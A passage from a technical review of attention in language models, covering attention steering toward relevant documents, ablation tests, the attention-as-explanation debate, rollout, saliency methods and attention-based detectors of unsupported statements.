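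The best result, 91.6%, was higher than the accuracy with the relevant document alone, so the change did more than undo distraction. Even without competing documents, the top contextual head gave the relevant document only 0.555 of its attention, so the model may have underused that document. The 91.6% is slightly inflated because it is the best of 65 combinations of strength and number of heads, all tried on the same questions. A stronger change in more heads could also lower accuracy, which fell below the original 59% with τ = 0.1 in 600 heads.

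### Focus directions

In practice nobody has labelled the relevant document, so Zhu and colleagues also trained "focus directions", one vector for the queries and one for the keys of each head. They trained them to maximize attention to the document in prompts that contained only the relevant one. At run time they add both vectors, multiplied by a strength α. Leaving aside the position encoding and the division by $\sqrt{d}$, the new logit is

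$$(q_i + \alpha d_Q)\cdot(k_j + \alpha d_K) = q_i \cdot k_j + \alpha\, d_Q \cdot k_j + \left(\alpha\, q_i \cdot d_K + \alpha^2 d_Q \cdot d_K\right)$$

The part in brackets is the same for every token *j*, so softmax cancels it, leaving each token with a bonus that depends on its key. The documents came before the question, so their keys could not depend on it. The bonus can therefore favour documents over the sink, or names over punctuation, but picking out the relevant document still depends on the original match.

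The measured shares fit this account. At α = 0.2 in five heads, the top head's share on the relevant document rose from 0.21 to 0.31, its share on the sink fell from 0.105 to 0.03, and its total share on irrelevant documents hardly changed. With stronger steering in 20 heads, the irrelevant documents caught up:

| Strength α | Relevant document | Strongest irrelevant document | Sink | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
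| 0 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.105 | 59.4% |
| 0.4 | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.006 | 67.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.003 | 65.1% |
| 1.0 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.0001 | 45.8% |

At α = 1, the bonus probably outweighed the match with the question. Accuracy was highest at α = 0.3, where it reached 67.1%, a gain about a quarter as large as the labelled method's.

Steering had mixed results on HELMET, a broad set of long-context tasks. At 64,000 tokens, it raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on one needle test from 48% to 63% but lowered the average score of the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-3B. Zhu and colleagues tried four settings for each combination of model, task type and length, two that increased attention to the documents and two that reduced it. They report that at least one setting beat the unsteered model in about 70% of the combinations. If all four had only random effects, at least one would beat the unsteered model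 80% of the time, so the 70% figure is not evidence that steering helps in general.

Steering a model for an unrelated purpose can also disturb retrieval. When *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) used ordinary steering vectors to control Llama-3.1-8B's output format, needle accuracy dropped sharply in prompts longer than 4,000 tokens.

### Which tokens get the extra attention

In *DySCO*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use retrieval heads to select which tokens should get more attention. Before generating each new token, their method averages the attention of these heads, selects the tokens that together hold at least 95% of it, and adds a constant to those tokens' attention logits in every head. They tested it on a task that requires following a path through a long list of connections, where the relevant line changes at every step.

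With 16,000 tokens of connections, the method raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 19% to 33%. Using random heads to choose which tokens to boost gave 20%, and keeping the choice fixed after the first step gave 23%. Sharpening all logits equally, as in temperature scaling, gave 25%. The benefit therefore depended on which tokens the method boosted and on updating that choice at later steps.

At 32,000 tokens, accuracy rose only from 1% to 2%, though the larger Qwen3-32B still improved from 21% to 33%. The 1% and 2% scores may overstate the failure, because a path counts as correct only if all four of its steps are. If the steps succeed independently, 1% corresponds to about 32% accuracy per step and 2% to about 38%.

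Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, found little or no benefit from extra attention. Their method, Relay-Aware Attention, adds up to 2 to the logits of articles, prepositions and punctuation in every head. The idea was that these tokens might pass information along a sentence. Attention to them rose by 16–24%, with these results:

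| Model | Effect |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | No significant improvement |
| Llama-3.2-1B | No significant improvement |
| OPT-1.3B | About 1.6 points better at distances of 10–30 tokens, 0.3 worse at 40–90 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Up to 5 points worse, but from only two runs |

Dangal and Shakya concluded that average attention mostly describes a model's behavior rather than controlling it. Their experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because it moved attention to function words, and the models processed Wikipedia text with no question to answer, so there was no target. They also measured the increase in attention only at a distance of five tokens, so it may not have occurred at the longer distances where they found no benefit.

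The increase of 16–24% was small for such a large bias. Adding 2 to a logit multiplies its relative weight by 7.4, so a rise of that size would be expected if function words already had about 80% of a head's attention. Either heads with little room to change dominated the average, or the average did not capture the full effect. It is also unclear whether the lack of improvement was in the models' predictions, because the paper reports effects on "degradation", which it defines as the decline of attention with distance.

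They also argue that this decline does not predict retrieval across models. They tested retrieval separately, without changing attention, by checking how often a model ranked the right name above three distractors. At 80 tokens, attention had fallen by 92% in GPT-2, which succeeded in 10% of trials, by 90% in Llama-3.2-1B, which succeeded in 58.5%, and by 82% in OPT-1.3B, which succeeded in 84%. The model whose attention declined least did best, which is the opposite of what they say, although three models are too few to establish a pattern.

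### Attention to the needle only, or to everything else

*Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* (Michalak and Abreu, 2025) tested whether a model needs attention to the needle while it processes the prompt, while it writes the answer, or both. These tests used RecurrentGemma-2B, which combines attention layers with recurrent layers that pass information from each token to the next. The paper used two larger models, RecurrentGemma-9B and Jamba-Mini-1.6, only in tests that switched off whole attention heads.

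In each phase, Michalak and Abreu either left the attention weights alone, kept only those on the needle, or removed only those on the needle. They also tried removing all attention while the model processed the prompt. They used 100 prompts of up to 4,096 tokens and scored answers by how much of the needle they repeated:

| Attention during the prompt | All attention during the answer | Needle only during the answer | Needle removed during the answer |
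|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50.3% | 85.7% | 3.7% |
| Needle only | 70.6% | 18.2% | 0.1% |
| Needle removed | 63.0% | 53.0% | 0.0% |
| None | 68.8% | 17.0% | 0.0% |

Removing attention to the needle while the model generated its answer almost eliminated retrieval, but removing it while the model processed the prompt did no harm. Retrieval therefore depended on attention from the generated tokens. Restricting attention to the needle during generation raised the score by 35 points, which suggests that the other text had been interfering.

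The attention layers reach back only 2,048 tokens, so some needles were out of reach. If the ten prompt lengths were evenly spaced, the needle was within reach in about 82% of prompts, and 85.7% is close to the best that direct attention could achieve. The results are also harder to apply to other models because the recurrent layers can carry context through the prompt when attention is off. In an ordinary transformer, turning attention off would leave each token with no information about the others.

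Another test suggests that the needle's attention share alone doesn't determine whether the model can retrieve it. Michalak and Abreu again kept only the needle during the answer, but spread its total weight evenly over its tokens. The needle's share in each head stayed the same, but the score fell from 85.7% to 3.7%. In the unmodified model, the weight peaked on the word the model had to write next, and the even spread removed that information. In every row of the table, the scores for this test were identical to those for removing the needle, which is a little suspicious, so the result needs to be replicated.

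### Necessary and sufficient attention

Attention to a passage is necessary if blocking that attention changes the answer. It is sufficient if the model still answers correctly when it can attend only to that passage and the question. In RecurrentGemma-2B, attention to the needle (the passage containing the answer) was close to necessary while the model was answering. It was largely sufficient if the model had read the prompt with normal attention, but not if the model could attend only to the needle both while reading the prompt and while answering.

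*Learning What Matters* (Allchin, 2026) shows that a passage can be sufficient for an answer without being necessary, or necessary without being sufficient. If a prompt states the same fact twice, blocking either copy alone changes nothing, so neither is necessary, though each is sufficient. A researcher who blocked one passage at a time would wrongly conclude that the model used neither. If the answer requires a chain of three records, all three can be necessary, while none should be sufficient alone. But when Allchin hid every record except the last, the model often copied the only value left, so that record passed the test of sufficiency even though the model had not followed the chain. The same shortcut could raise scores in any test that keeps only the needle.

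Allchin also tested pretrained models on 16 short statements of codes, two of which gave outdated versions of the correct code. Qwen2.5-7B chose the current code 96% of the time. When it was right, hiding the current statement always changed its answer, hiding a random statement changed it 1% of the time, and the current statement alone was always enough for the right answer. Yet the models often attended to an outdated statement without relying on it. An outdated statement received more attention than the current one in 43% of cases for Qwen2.5-7B and 72% for Yi-1.5-9B, which made almost no errors.

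Gemma-2-9B attended to the outdated statements about as often as Qwen did (45%) but answered correctly only 56% of the time. When a trained selector hid all but two of the statements, Gemma's accuracy rose to at least 98%. Heavy attention to a distractor can therefore cause errors in one model but not in another, and blocking the distractor shows whether it does.

### Blocking the answer options from the passage

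In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) tested 21 models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions about a passage. Accuracy was 69.26% when the passage came before the question and options, and 54.54% when it came after them. When the passage comes last, the causal mask prevents the options from attending to it. To test whether this caused the difference, Ok and Lee put the passage first but blocked the options' attention to it. Accuracy fell to 42.46%.

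The final token could still attend to both the passage and the options, but this was not enough to make up for the block. Ok and Lee also tried the reverse, taking the options' internal vectors from a run with the passage first and inserting them into a run with the passage last. This raised accuracy by 6.0 points, or about 40% of the difference between the two orders, so vectors that already combined an option with the passage were sufficient for part of the improvement.

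The 26.8-point fall overstates the importance of the blocked connection, though. Putting the passage last removes the same connection and costs only 14.7 points. The difference is clearest on SciQ, a set of science questions that models can often answer without the passage:

| Model | Passage first | Passage last | Passage first, options blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.0% | 94.9% | 94.4% |
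| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.3% | 91.8% | 89.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.3% | 96.2% | 79.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97.8% | 93.3% | 24.5% |

Guessing among four options gives 25% accuracy. Qwen2.5-3B lost even the answers it could give when the options had no access to the passage, so the block must have damaged something besides that access. The paper's text gives average losses of 25 to 28 points for the three model families, but its results for individual models average 40 points for Qwen, 13 for Llama and 11 for Gemma.

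The attention sink may explain the difference. Llama and Gemma prompts normally begin with a start marker, which the block would not cover. Qwen prompts normally have none, so the block may have covered the tokens that served as the sink. Repeating the test with the first few tokens unblocked would check this.

### Indirect routes and the trained range

Blocking attention can also understate how much a model relies on the blocked text. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) blocked the final token's attention to the question in models that accept images. Punctuation and other tokens between the question and the answer had already attended to the question, so the final token could still get the question's content from them. The test therefore measured only the importance of the direct connection. In a retrieval prompt, if only the final token's attention to the target were blocked, it could still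 get the target's content from the question's tokens.

Blocking many connections closes these routes but is more likely to put the model in a state that never occurred in training. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) warned that setting internal values to zero can do this, and *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention often do. Liu raised this kind of objection to masked filler. An intervention can also mislead when it appears to succeed. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites a case in which a change produced the expected answer through a pathway the model does not normally use, although researchers disagree about how common this is.

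Controls help separate the effect of blocking the chosen connection from general damage. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) blocks other kinds of connections in the same layers for comparison. For retrieval, a researcher could block an equally long piece of filler. They could also compare the results of blocking a connection with those from a prompt that naturally lacks it, as the two orders in Ok and Lee's experiment allow.

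Another check is whether a small change, within the range the model normally produces, has an effect in the same direction. Zhu and colleagues' experiment passes this test. With τ = 0.6, an attention share of 0.209 on the relevant document rises to 0.39, still below the 0.555 that the same head gave the document when it was alone in the prompt. Accuracy still improved, and improved further as they applied the change to more of the top 20 heads.

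## Attention compared with other measures of what the model used

Blocking or boosting attention to a passage shows whether an answer depends on that attention. But most researchers only record the weights and assume that the model relied on text with large weights. They can check this assumption by comparing attention with other measures of importance, such as how much the output changes when a word is removed. The first comparisons, in 2019, used small text classifiers, and later ones used language models with long prompts.

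### The dispute over attention as explanation

In 2019, many language systems processed a text with a recurrent network and then applied a single attention layer to its output. Researchers often highlighted the words with the largest attention weights and presented them as the reason for a prediction. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that if this were right, words with high attention should also be important by other measures, and moving the attention to other words should change the prediction.

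They compared attention with two such measures. A gradient shows how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in a word's input, and leave-one-out shows how far the output moves when the word is deleted. The comparison used Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two measures rank all the words in the same order and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. Most of their tasks were classification, but the table also includes question answering, which is closest to retrieval:

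| Task | Attention and gradients, recurrent network | Attention and leave-one-out, recurrent network | Attention and gradients, words processed separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying movie reviews | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Questions that need one fact from a short story | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.66 |
| Questions that need two facts | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.84 |

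A correlation of 0.20 means that attention and gradients put about 60% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% for unrelated rankings. The correlations were much higher in a simpler model that processed each word separately. This suggests the recurrent network caused much of the disagreement by mixing information between words before the attention layer, so that a weight on one word was partly a weight on its neighbours.

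Changing the attention weights often had little effect on the model's prediction. In one negative movie review, the original weights highlighted the word "waste". Jain and Wallace found other weights that highlighted "was" and gave the same prediction, and randomly shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006. However, shuffling changed the prediction considerably for hospital notes in which a few words reveal that a patient has diabetes.

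*Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) tested whether attention weights at least rank the vectors entering the attention layer by their importance to a classifier's decision. Serrano and Smith set some weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and checked whether the decision changed. In recurrent models that attended to whole sentences, removing the sentence with the largest weight left the decision unchanged in about 85–91% of documents.

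Serrano and Smith also removed items one at a time, in order of either attention or gradients, until the decision changed. In every model that mixed information between words before the attention layer, the gradient order changed the decision sooner at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did. In models without this mixing, attention generally did as well as gradients or better. They concluded that attention is a noisy predictor of importance.

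Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted that the correlations were weak but objected to the experiments with alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, without checking whether any trained model would produce them. A classifier that reduces 179 words to one number can easily reach the same number in several ways. Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that attention can be one explanation of a prediction without being the only one.

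They also checked whether the classifiers needed attention at all. On news topics, giving every word the same weight lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, only from 0.964 to 0.960. Changing the attention in such a model can't reveal much, because the attention hardly matters.

To make a fairer test, "Attention is not not Explanation" trained whole models to give the same predictions as the original with different attention. This partly worked. On movie reviews, the new model's F1 score was 0.906, about the same as the original's 0.902, although its attention was quite different. The paper then tested the attention weights from both models in a simple model that processed words separately. That model scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.700 with the alternative ones and 0.863 with equal weights for every word. The original weights therefore contained useful information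 about which words mattered, which the alternative weights mostly lacked. On the anemia dataset, one of four tested, the two sets worked equally well.

The disagreement was partly about what "explanation" means. A plausible explanation makes sense to a person, while a faithful one describes what produced the output. Jain and Wallace wanted faithful explanations, and Wiegreffe and Pinter agreed that, given their own results, researchers should be cautious about treating attention as the only faithful explanation.

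Later work supports the idea that mixing was a large part of the problem. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) modified recurrent networks to keep the vectors of different words distinct, and shuffling the attention then changed the output significantly. The task also matters, according to an overview that *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) cites. Wiegreffe and Pinter had already noticed that shuffling the attention without changing the output was much harder on the questions about CNN articles, where the model had to pick out a name.

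These results don't transfer directly to language models. The classifiers had one or two attention layers and a few possible outputs, while a language model retrieving a passkey has to produce specific content from one place in the prompt. Experiments on language models can also put the answer at a known position and change the attention to it, as Zhu and colleagues did. But the mixing that complicated the classifier results happens in every layer of a transformer.

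### Why a weight is not a contribution

A head multiplies each value vector by its attention weight, so a token's contribution depends on both. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the length of the product:

$$c_{ij} = \lVert \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j) \rVert = \alpha_{ij}\, \lVert f(x_j) \rVert$$

Here $f(x_j)$ is token *j*'s value vector after the head's output matrix has converted it to the form that the head adds to the residual stream. This measure is called norm-weighted attention, because a norm is the length of a vector. In this invented example, a head attends to only two tokens, and their vectors have two entries each:

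| Token | Weight | Converted value vector | Its length | Contribution | Length of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token of the prompt | 0.80 | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | (0.24, 0.32) | 0.4 |
| Target | 0.20 | (4, 0) | 4 | (0.80, 0) | 0.8 |

The first token gets four times as much attention as the target but contributes half as much to the head's output. A researcher who looked only at the attention weights would conclude that the target had little effect on that output.

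Kobayashi and colleagues found this pattern in BERT, an older transformer in which tokens can attend in both directions. The marker that separates two passages received a lot of attention but contributed little. Across heads and texts, the attention weight on this marker and the length of its vector had a rank correlation of −0.69, so higher weights tended to go with shorter vectors. For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06. Raw weights therefore exaggerated the marker's importance but did not consistently do so for ordinary words. That is a good reason to report a sink's share separately, although BERT is not a text generator and its numbers may not apply to newer models.

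Vector lengths also varied among ordinary words, and common words had shorter vectors in BERT. A word's rarity had a rank correlation of 0.75 with its vector's length but almost no correlation with attention. The longest vector was 13 times as long as the shortest in the head with the most variation, but lengths in a typical head varied much less, with a standard deviation of about 22% of the average.

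Norm-weighted attention still ignores the direction of the vectors. In the example, if later layers used only the second entry of the output, the first token would determine the result and the target would have no effect. Two contributions with large norms can also have little joint effect because they point in opposite directions and cancel.

Even an exact measure of one head's output would not show how much that head affects the answer. If two heads carry the same fact, the answer may not change when either one stops attending to the target. A low attention weight on the target in one head is therefore weak evidence that the model missed it, and a high weight doesn't prove that the head was needed.

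The target's content may also have moved to another token before the reading token attends to anything. Allchin tested this in small transformers trained on chains of three records, where the question names the first record, each record points to the next, and the last holds the answer. He trained a selector to imitate the attention from the token where the answer is due, and let the model use only the three blocks of text, out of 32, that the selector picked. In one model, the selector always kept the first and last records and never the middle one, and the model's accuracy was 37%. With a selector trained on the known chain, which kept all three records, accuracy was 99%.

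All four models could solve the chains with the full text, but accuracy with the imitating selector ranged from 36% to 98%. The models had followed the pointers in earlier layers and at earlier tokens, so the final attention covered the chain in some models and skipped part of it in others. Attention can therefore give very different estimates of which text mattered in two models with the same accuracy.

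### Following attention through the layers

Attention rollout is an attempt to trace weights in late layers back to the original tokens. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, average the heads in each layer to get one table of weights, $\bar{A}$, and account for the residual stream by assuming that half of each token's new vector comes from its old one. Multiplying the tables gives each input token's cumulative influence:

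$$R = \tilde{A}_L \cdots \tilde{A}_2 \tilde{A}_1, \qquad \tilde{A}_\ell = \tfrac{1}{2}\bar{A}_\ell + \tfrac{1}{2} I$$

*I* is a table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and *L* is the number of layers. The earlier four-token example is a rollout over three layers that each kept half of the old vector, and it gave the first token an influence of 0.38.

A related method, attention flow, treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and calculates how much could flow from an input token to the output. Abnar and Zuidema compared both methods with raw attention in a six-layer model that predicts whether a missing verb is singular or plural, and in a larger model that classifies the sentiment of a sentence. The table shows the rank correlations in the last layer:

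| Method | With the effect of blanking out each word, verb model | With gradients, verb model | With gradients, sentiment model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| Rollout | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| Flow | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.14 |

Raw attention did much better in the first layer of the verb model, where its correlation with the effect of blanking out words was 0.69. The correlation fell to about zero in the middle layers, as expected if mixing were the problem. Rollout greatly improved the correlation in this model's last layer but made little difference in the sentiment model.

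Rollout ignores the value vectors and the feed-forward layers, and it averages attention across heads, which hides the differences between them. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats it as a summary of how attention connects the tokens, not as a record of how the model's vectors change. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) adds that Abnar and Zuidema compared rollout only with scores from the same model, not with an independent standard of which words were relevant.

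Language models pose a further problem because they use a causal mask. Abnar and Zuidema, whose own models had none, warn that the mask makes rollout favour the beginning of the text. Researchers would have to correct for this before using rollout to compare an instruction at the beginning with a target in the middle.

Allchin's results show how much the success of such methods depends on the model. In his small transformers, he traced the path with the largest product of attention weights from the answer back through the layers. Keeping only the text on this path gave 90–99% accuracy on chains, compared with 41–87% for text chosen by the final attention alone. But in three pretrained models from the Qwen and Yi families, on chains of two records written in ordinary language, the path, rollout and the final attention each found both records in at most 10% of the prompts that the models solved.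 A single head, chosen on separate prompts, found both in 39–71%, which shows that averaging over heads had hidden attention to the chain.

### Attention often covers more text than the answer needs

In *Revisiting Long-Context Modeling from Context Denoising Perspective*, Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025) compared attention with gradients in a task closer to a needle test. They gave Llama-3.1-8B prompts of up to 64,000 tokens that contained supporting facts, misleading facts, irrelevant documents and rare words. They classed both the supporting and the misleading facts as "critical" because both were related to the answer.

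Their Fact Retrieval score is the fraction of a segment's tokens that have some of the highest weights in the prompt while the model writes its answer. For a head *h* and a segment *G*,

$$\mathrm{FR}_h(G) = \frac{|S_h \cap G|}{|G|}$$

where $S_h$ is the set of tokens whose weights are among the *k* highest in that head. They averaged this over all heads. It differs from an attention share because a token just inside the top *k* counts as much as one with nearly all the weight.

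They compared it with what they call an integrated gradient score, which multiplies each weight by the size of the loss's gradient with respect to that weight:

$$\mathrm{IG}_{ij} = \alpha_{ij} \left| \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \alpha_{ij}} \right|$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is small when the model gives the correct answer a high probability. A token therefore scores high if it gets attention and a small change in that attention would affect the correct answer's probability.

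The Fact Retrieval scores were higher for supporting facts than for misleading ones when the model answered correctly, and the reverse was true when it answered wrongly. But in both cases the scores also showed substantial attention to irrelevant text. The gradient scores were much higher for critical facts than for irrelevant text, whether the answer was right or wrong.

This supports using gradients to filter out irrelevant text, but it doesn't support using them for every diagnosis. A misleading fact counts as critical, so the gradient score can be high on the passage that caused an error. The attention scores already showed which kind of fact dominated in right and wrong answers. Averaging over all heads probably also added irrelevant tokens. The gradient score contains the attention weight as a factor, so the two measures are not independent.

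Allchin measured the same excess in a different way. In one of his tasks, the prompt gave several values for the same key and only the last one was correct. The task's design fixes which records determine the answer. He calls these records the causal evidence set, and he checked that the models could answer from them alone. He also hid parts of the text to measure which blocks the answer depended on. This measured evidence set contains every block that is enough by itself for the right answer or, if no block is, every block whose removal changes the answer.

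The measured set averaged 1.4 to 1.6 of the 32 blocks, depending on the model. The smallest set covering 90% of the final attention contained 13 to 15 blocks, about nine times as many, and included at least one outdated value in every example.

This gap depends partly on the 90% limit, because when attention has a long tail, a set that covers most of it must include many small weights. Attention was often much better at ranking the blocks. When only one record had the key in the question, that record's block had the highest attention in 99% of the examples the models solved. Even when the prompt contained outdated values, keeping only the three blocks chosen by a selector that imitated attention gave 93% accuracy, the same as a selector trained on the known evidence. The top of an attention ranking can therefore be reliable even when attention is spread over far more text than the answer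 needs.

### Gradients and ablations have faults too

A stress test with long prompts raised doubts about how well measures designed to find important inputs work. *Order in the Court* (2021) cites an objection from the original dispute that researchers could simply use one of these measures if attention is an imperfect one. That objection assumes the measures work well.

In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (NeurIPS 2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues hid a made-up password in essays and asked the model for it. They kept only the prompts that the model answered correctly, then used each method to divide 100% of the importance among the prompt's tokens. The hit ratio is the percentage assigned to the instruction, the password sentence and the question, since the rest of the prompt was filler that should not matter.

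The table gives the results for Mistral-7B. The last two columns compare the average score of a relevant token with that of a filler token. They were calculated for this report from the published ratios, using a count of 72 relevant tokens, which is implied by the result for equal scores.

| Method | Hit ratio, 1,000 tokens | Hit ratio, 10,000 tokens | Relevant ÷ filler, 1,000 tokens | Relevant ÷ filler, 10,000 tokens |
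|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal score for every token | 7.2% | 0.7% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Size of the gradient | 10.2% | 1.2% | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Input multiplied by gradient | 13.6% | 1.8% | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| AtMan, which suppresses attention to each token | 20.2% | 3.1% | 3.3 | 4.4 |
| AT2, a linear model based on attention | 20.4% | 5.6% | 3.3 | 8.2 |
| ABO, the new method | 45.3% | 15.4% | 10.7 | 25.2 |

The last two columns show that the methods in the table distinguished relevant tokens from filler at least as well at 10,000 tokens as at 1,000, although Zhang, Wang and colleagues concluded that existing methods collapse in long prompts. The hit ratios fell sharply because of dilution, which makes the hit ratio a poor way to compare prompts of different lengths.

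The gradient methods were still weak at both lengths, scoring relevant tokens only 1.5 to 2.5 times as high as filler tokens. But even a weak ranking can be useful. In a separate test on Wikipedia questions, Zhang, Wang and colleagues deleted the 90% of tokens with the lowest scores and had Qwen3-14B answer from the rest. Accuracy was 41.0% when they ranked tokens by the size of the gradient, and 3.6% when every token had the same score.

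ABO adds an adjustable number to each token's attention logits, the same in every head and layer, and searches for the numbers that make the answer most probable while keeping them small. It was clearly the best method in the table, but it measures which tokens would support the answer if they got more attention, which is not quite the same as which tokens produced the answer in the unmodified run. It also needs a separate search for every prompt, and its results can vary between runs.

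Gradients measure the effect of a tiny change, so they can be small even for text the model needs, a weakness that long prompts make more visible. If a logistic function converts a score into a probability *p*, its slope is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 but only 0.001 at 0.999. A target that makes the model almost certain can therefore have a tiny gradient, even though deleting it would make the answer wrong.

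Integrated gradients, as usually defined, reduce this problem by averaging the gradient along a path from a neutral input to the real one, though the result depends on which neutral input the researcher chooses. Tang and colleagues' formula uses the gradient at a single point, so it doesn't reduce the problem in this way. It also takes the gradient's absolute value, which hides whether more attention to a token would help or hurt. The formula needs the gradients of every layer's weights, so even with eight 92-gigabyte GPUs, the team could compute it only for prompts of up to 12,000 tokens. For longer prompts, they approximated it with the gradients of the input vectors.

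Ablation removes or hides text and directly measures the effect of that large change, but it can miss a fact that the prompt states twice and can lead the model to copy whatever value remains. It is also slow because each hidden record requires a separate run. With a 3-billion-parameter model, Allchin needed 17 minutes for 2,000 prompts with 16 records each and 150 minutes for 600 prompts with 128 records each. On his small models, selecting text by ablation worked best, followed by gradients and then attention. This ranking is informative because he knew which records contained the answer, whereas Jain and Wallace could compare attention only with other estimates.

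### Predicting errors without explaining them

A measure can predict errors without identifying their cause. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, used attention to detect statements that the text in the prompt did not support. While the model writes, each head's lookback ratio compares its attention to the prompt with its attention to the words already written:

$$\text{lookback ratio} = \frac{a_{\text{prompt}}}{a_{\text{prompt}} + a_{\text{written}}}$$

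Both quantities are averages per token. If a head gives an average weight of 0.0006 to each prompt token and 0.0014 to each written token, its ratio is 0.3.

Chuang and colleagues had Llama-2-7B-Chat summarize 1,000 news articles and answer 2,655 questions about documents, and GPT-4o marked the unsupported parts. They then trained a linear classifier on the ratios of all 1,024 heads. These scores are the chance, in percent, that the classifier rates a randomly chosen supported passage above an unsupported one, so guessing would give 50:

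| Input to the classifier | Trained and tested on questions | Trained on questions, tested on summaries | Trained on summaries, tested on questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback ratios | 91.2 | 85.3 | 82.0 |
| Model's internal vectors, layer 28 | 91.4 | 83.6 | 84.7 |

The attention ratios were about as informative as the much richer internal vectors in tests where the start and end of each supported or unsupported passage were already marked. When the classifiers had to judge every stretch of eight tokens instead, the ratio-based classifier's scores on the new task fell to about 66, compared with 58–59 for the one using internal vectors.

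More attention to the prompt went with supported text in some heads and unsupported text in others. A classifier that used 100 heads of only one kind scored 74–75 on summaries, while one that used the 100 most influential heads of either kind scored 83. Chuang and colleagues suggest that some heads ground the answer in the prompt while others keep it consistent with what the model has already written. Averaging the share of attention on the prompt across all heads would hide this difference.

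They also used the classifier to choose among eight possible continuations at each step. In a set of news summaries, the percentage with no unsupported content rose from 49.0% to 58.6%. The method did not change the model's attention, so the improvement does not show that low attention to the prompt caused the errors. The lookback ratio also does not distinguish between parts of the prompt, so a model that copied a distractor word for word could have a high ratio. The classifier might therefore miss errors that measuring attention to each passage separately could reveal.

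A classifier trained on one model's heads does not necessarily work for another model. *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) compared the lookback ratios of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers of 32 heads, at the same unsupported word. The ratios of heads in matching positions correlated at only 0.04. In one matching pair, the ratio was close to the maximum in Llama and close to zero in Mistral.

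Their own detector ignores the order of the heads within each layer, so they can apply it to models it was not trained on. In tests with 16 language models, it detected unsupported statements and successful attempts to bypass safety rules better than earlier methods, by up to 14 points on the same kind of score. The detector also uses the probability of each generated token, so attention may not account for all of the improvement.
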